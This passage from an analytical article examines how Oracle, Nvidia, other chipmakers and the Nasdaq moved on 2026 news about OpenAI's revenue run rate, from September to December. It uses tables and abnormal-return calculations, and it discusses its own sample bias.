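Axios published the $70 billion figure at 10:15 a.m. in New York. Oracle's shares had opened at $132.84 and stayed fairly steady early on, but by 11 a.m. they had jumped to $142.88, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Surges 7.6% in a Single Session to $142.88* (2026). Microsoft's shares, which had been down, also turned positive after the news, according to 杨's Wallstreetcn article *报道：OpenAI年化经常性收入逼近700亿美元，甲骨文股价一度涨超8%*.

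Oracle then lost about half of its gain. *Oracle (NYSE:ORCL) Stock Price Up 4%* (Walen, 2026) gives a last price of $137.85, up from $132.60 at the previous close. The article came out more than an hour after trading ended, so this was probably at or very near the closing price.

Chipmakers' stocks gained little. Nvidia rose early in the day but closed 0.7% lower, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen etwas tiefer, Dow Jones verliert 0,3 %* (2026). The table compares that day with October 8.

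| Share or index | September 29, run rate reported near $70 billion | October 8, run rate reported near $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | +4.0% | −5.5% |
| Nvidia | −0.7% | −2.9% |
| AMD | slightly lower | −3.9% |
| Micron | +1.1% | −4.8% |
| S&P 500 | −0.17% | −0.47% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.09% | −1.25% |

Abnormal returns remove the effect of the general market. With the same assumed betas against the S&P 500 as before (1.5 for Oracle and 1.8 for Nvidia), Oracle's abnormal return was +4.2% on September 29 and −4.8% on October 8, while Nvidia's was −0.4% and −2.1%. Oracle's abnormal gain on the first date was therefore nearly as large as its abnormal loss on the second, whereas Nvidia had no abnormal gain to match its loss.

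This comparison is fair only if the two pieces of news were equally surprising, and they may not have been. The last figure in the press before September 29 was just over $40 billion, so the new one was almost $30 billion higher. But investors knew OpenAI was growing, and if they had expected about $50 billion by the end of September, the new figure was $20 billion above their expectations, the same size as the later correction.

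Oracle's shares had fallen roughly 15% between September 10, when they traded at about $155, and September 28. During that time investors were worried about Oracle's data-centre projects, including one for OpenAI that Oracle might delay or abandon, according to an earlier Reuters report. Extra revenue for a customer adds little to the value of a supplier's fixed contract unless payment is in doubt. Oracle's large gain therefore suggests that its shareholders had serious doubts about whether OpenAI would pay.

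One possible reason chipmakers responded so differently is that they couldn't have sold many more chips in the short run. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, was still saying a week later that demand for computing exceeded supply, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). If a chipmaker is already selling everything it can produce, more demand from OpenAI can't raise its sales by much, although it might support higher prices. A large enough fall in demand would still reduce its sales.

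Other news may also have hidden a positive response on September 29. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower amid AI safety concerns, poor economic data* (2026) mentions a warning in Anthropic's draft prospectus that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and a report that OpenAI had shelved a new model because of safety concerns. US consumer confidence had fallen to its lowest since 2014, and the 30-year Treasury yield reached its highest since 2002. The Axios story could have caused Nvidia's early gain, and the other news could then have erased it.

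The correction also cancelled the earlier number and made investors less sure of any figure they read about OpenAI. The original report had not raised their confidence in such figures. Many investors could also take profits by then, since the Nasdaq had risen 3% between September 29 and its record on October 6.

Some of that 3% may have been a delayed response to the $70 billion figure. But Xinhua attributes the gains on October 6 to Su's remarks, good results from Nvidia's supplier Foxconn and a small fall in bond yields. Even after its loss on October 8, the Nasdaq was 1.5% higher than on September 29.

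### October 9: a forecast of $70 billion

OpenAI had given its year-end forecast of $70 billion or more to investors in its funding talks, and Bloomberg reported it early on Friday, October 9. Most of the expected increase would come from growth in sales to businesses, according to Dina.

OpenAI would have to grow about 12% a month to go from $50 billion to $70 billion in three months. Its reported growth of 70% to 77% in the third quarter is about 19% to 21% a month, so the forecast allowed for a considerable slowdown. But OpenAI gave the forecast to people it was asking for money, so it had a reason to be optimistic.

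Technology futures rose that morning, but technology shares had recovered only weakly by the close. The Nasdaq gained 172.83 points, or 0.6%, to 27,366.17, according to CP24's *Wall Street finishes its record-setting week with gains* (2026). That was half of what it had lost the day before. The S&P 500 gained slightly more than it had lost.

Most of Friday's gains were outside technology. The sector rose only 0.4% after falling 1.78% on Thursday, and chipmakers fell again, according to TheStreet Pro's *A Broad Friday Rally Takes the S&P 500 Just Below Record Highs*. The health insurer Humana rose 11.6% after encouraging data about its quality ratings. American Tower, which owns mobile phone masts, rose 9.3% after SpaceX announced a purchase of radio spectrum. The Associated Press report that CP24 carried didn't list OpenAI's forecast among the reasons for the gains.

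Chipmakers' further losses on Friday count against the view that Thursday's fall was mainly an overreaction. If it had been, chipmakers should have been among Friday's biggest gainers, because investors could by then read both the accounting explanation and a strong forecast. Friday's closing prices don't suggest that investors regretted selling, though one day may have been too short for a full recovery.

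Adam Crisafulli of the research firm Vital Knowledge attributed the sell-off to "extreme positioning imbalances", meaning that too many investors had made the same bet on AI shares and still had more to sell. He didn't expect a quick rebound. He also said the declining appeal of independent AI developers was a bigger issue for AI than the difference between gross and net revenue. His view combines parts of the fragile-market and dependence readings.

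Tokyo's Nikkei index finished almost unchanged that Friday. SoftBank has one of the largest weightings in the index, so a fall in its shares as large as April's would probably have lowered the index unless gains in other shares had offset it.

### The decline in mid-October

Crisafulli was right about the rebound. The Nasdaq lost about 4.5% the following week and closed at roughly 26,140 on October 16. It fell 2.1% that Friday, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026), and most of the remaining loss came on October 14, after the inflation report.

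The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) attributes the pressure on technology shares that week to fears that higher interest rates would reduce investment in AI infrastructure. Investors were also uneasy about the cost of AI development. The Nasdaq then rose 1.1% on Monday, October 19, as buyers returned to chipmakers.

In the two weeks after October 8, the Nasdaq had three bigger falls, on October 14, 16 and 22, so moves as large as October 8's were common that month.

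The Nasdaq's record close of 27,599.79 on October 6 probably still stood in early December. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that the index was about 12% below its October record on November 5. Its close that day was 11.9% below the October 6 figure. The index also probably never returned to its October 7 close of 27,538.69, the level just before the OpenAI report. The S&P 500 returned to its own pre-report level in one day.

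### November 5: financing, returns and the elections

The Nasdaq fell 5.5% to 24,315 on November 5, more than four times its percentage loss on October 8. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), Reuters attributed the fall to investors' worries about how companies would finance AI projects, whether the spending would earn an adequate return, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

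None of these was a new figure for OpenAI's revenue, though two are related to it. AI spending can earn a good return only if OpenAI and its rivals find enough paying customers, and OpenAI needs outside financing to meet its commitments. Falling share prices were also making it harder for OpenAI to raise money, whatever its revenue, and had contributed to the cut in its funding target in October.

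The OpenAI report probably didn't cause most of the decline, although October 8 was near the start. The Nasdaq lost about 3,285 points between its record on October 6 and the close on November 5. It lost about 345 of those points, or 11%, on October 8 and regained half of them the next day. It lost around 1,415 points, or 43% of the total, on November 5.

The report may still have done some lasting damage by making investors more doubtful about AI revenue and therefore quicker to sell on later bad news. The order of events can't show whether it did, because a decline could easily have started without any news from OpenAI. Bond yields were already rising before October 8, and chip shares had fallen sharply in mid-September.

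### December 4: behind target again

OpenAI's revenue was again part of the explanation when stocks fell on December 4. The Nasdaq fell 586 points, or 2.4%, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was behind its fourth-quarter targets. It closed at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). The day before, it had been almost 2% above its November 5 close, and the fall left it slightly below.

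Nvidia lost nearly 8% after a separate report that it might delay a quarterly filing. If Nvidia makes up an eighth of the Nasdaq Composite, its fall alone lowered the index by about 1 percentage point, and the other companies fell by about 1.6% on average. The same calculation for October 8 gives a fall of about 1% without Nvidia. The other companies therefore fell more in December, but part of their decline was probably a response to Nvidia's news, since investors tend to sell other chipmakers when the largest one has a problem.

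The Journal's report also made it look less likely that OpenAI would reach a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI could still reach that figure, because its internal targets may have been higher than the forecast it gave investors.

### Comparing the episodes

The table shows price changes at the market close where possible. The New York figures for April 28 are the latest that the press reported that day and may not match the close exactly.

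| Date in 2026 | News | Main moves | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 28 | OpenAI missed targets for users and revenue | Nasdaq down more than 1%, Oracle more than 4%, Nvidia 3.3%, SoftBank 9.9% | Unclear; investors already knew some of the news |
| September 29 | Run rate reported near $70 billion | Nasdaq −0.09%, Oracle +4.0%, Nvidia −0.7% | AI safety worries, weak consumer confidence, high bond yields |
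| October 8 | Run rate reported near $50 billion | Nasdaq −1.25%, Oracle −5.5%, Nvidia −2.9% | Oil prices, Samsung's results, profit-taking |
| October 9 | OpenAI forecast $70 billion or more by year-end | Nasdaq +0.6%, technology sector +0.4%, chipmakers lower | Company news in health insurance and telecoms |
| November 5 | No new OpenAI revenue figure among the causes Reuters gave | Nasdaq −5.5% | Financing, returns on AI spending, midterm elections |
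| December 4 | OpenAI reported behind fourth-quarter targets | Nasdaq −2.4%, Nvidia nearly −8% | Possible delay to Nvidia's quarterly filing |

Leaving out November 5, the Nasdaq moved in the same direction as the news about OpenAI on four days out of five. This is weak evidence of a link, because an index equally likely to rise or fall each day would match the news at least four times out of five about 19% of the time (6/32). Oracle's stock matched the news on all three days for which the table gives its move, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

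These days are also a biased sample, because journalists write about a link between OpenAI and the stock market when shares have moved. A revenue report that left prices unchanged is easy to miss. A proper test would involve listing every significant report about OpenAI's revenue first and then looking up the prices. October 8 and 9 shouldn't count as separate tests, because the forecast was partly a response to the previous day's story.

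The timing of share price moves within the day makes it very likely that investors trade on news of OpenAI's revenue, and is stronger evidence of this than the closing moves. Oracle jumped within 45 minutes of the Axios story, and on October 8 technology shares fell faster after the Financial Times published its report. These moves don't show how much a given change in OpenAI's revenue affects the value of a company like Nvidia. Estimating that would take many more revenue reports, preferably on days with little other news. If OpenAI lists its shares in 2027, its quarterly results will provide four such reports a year.
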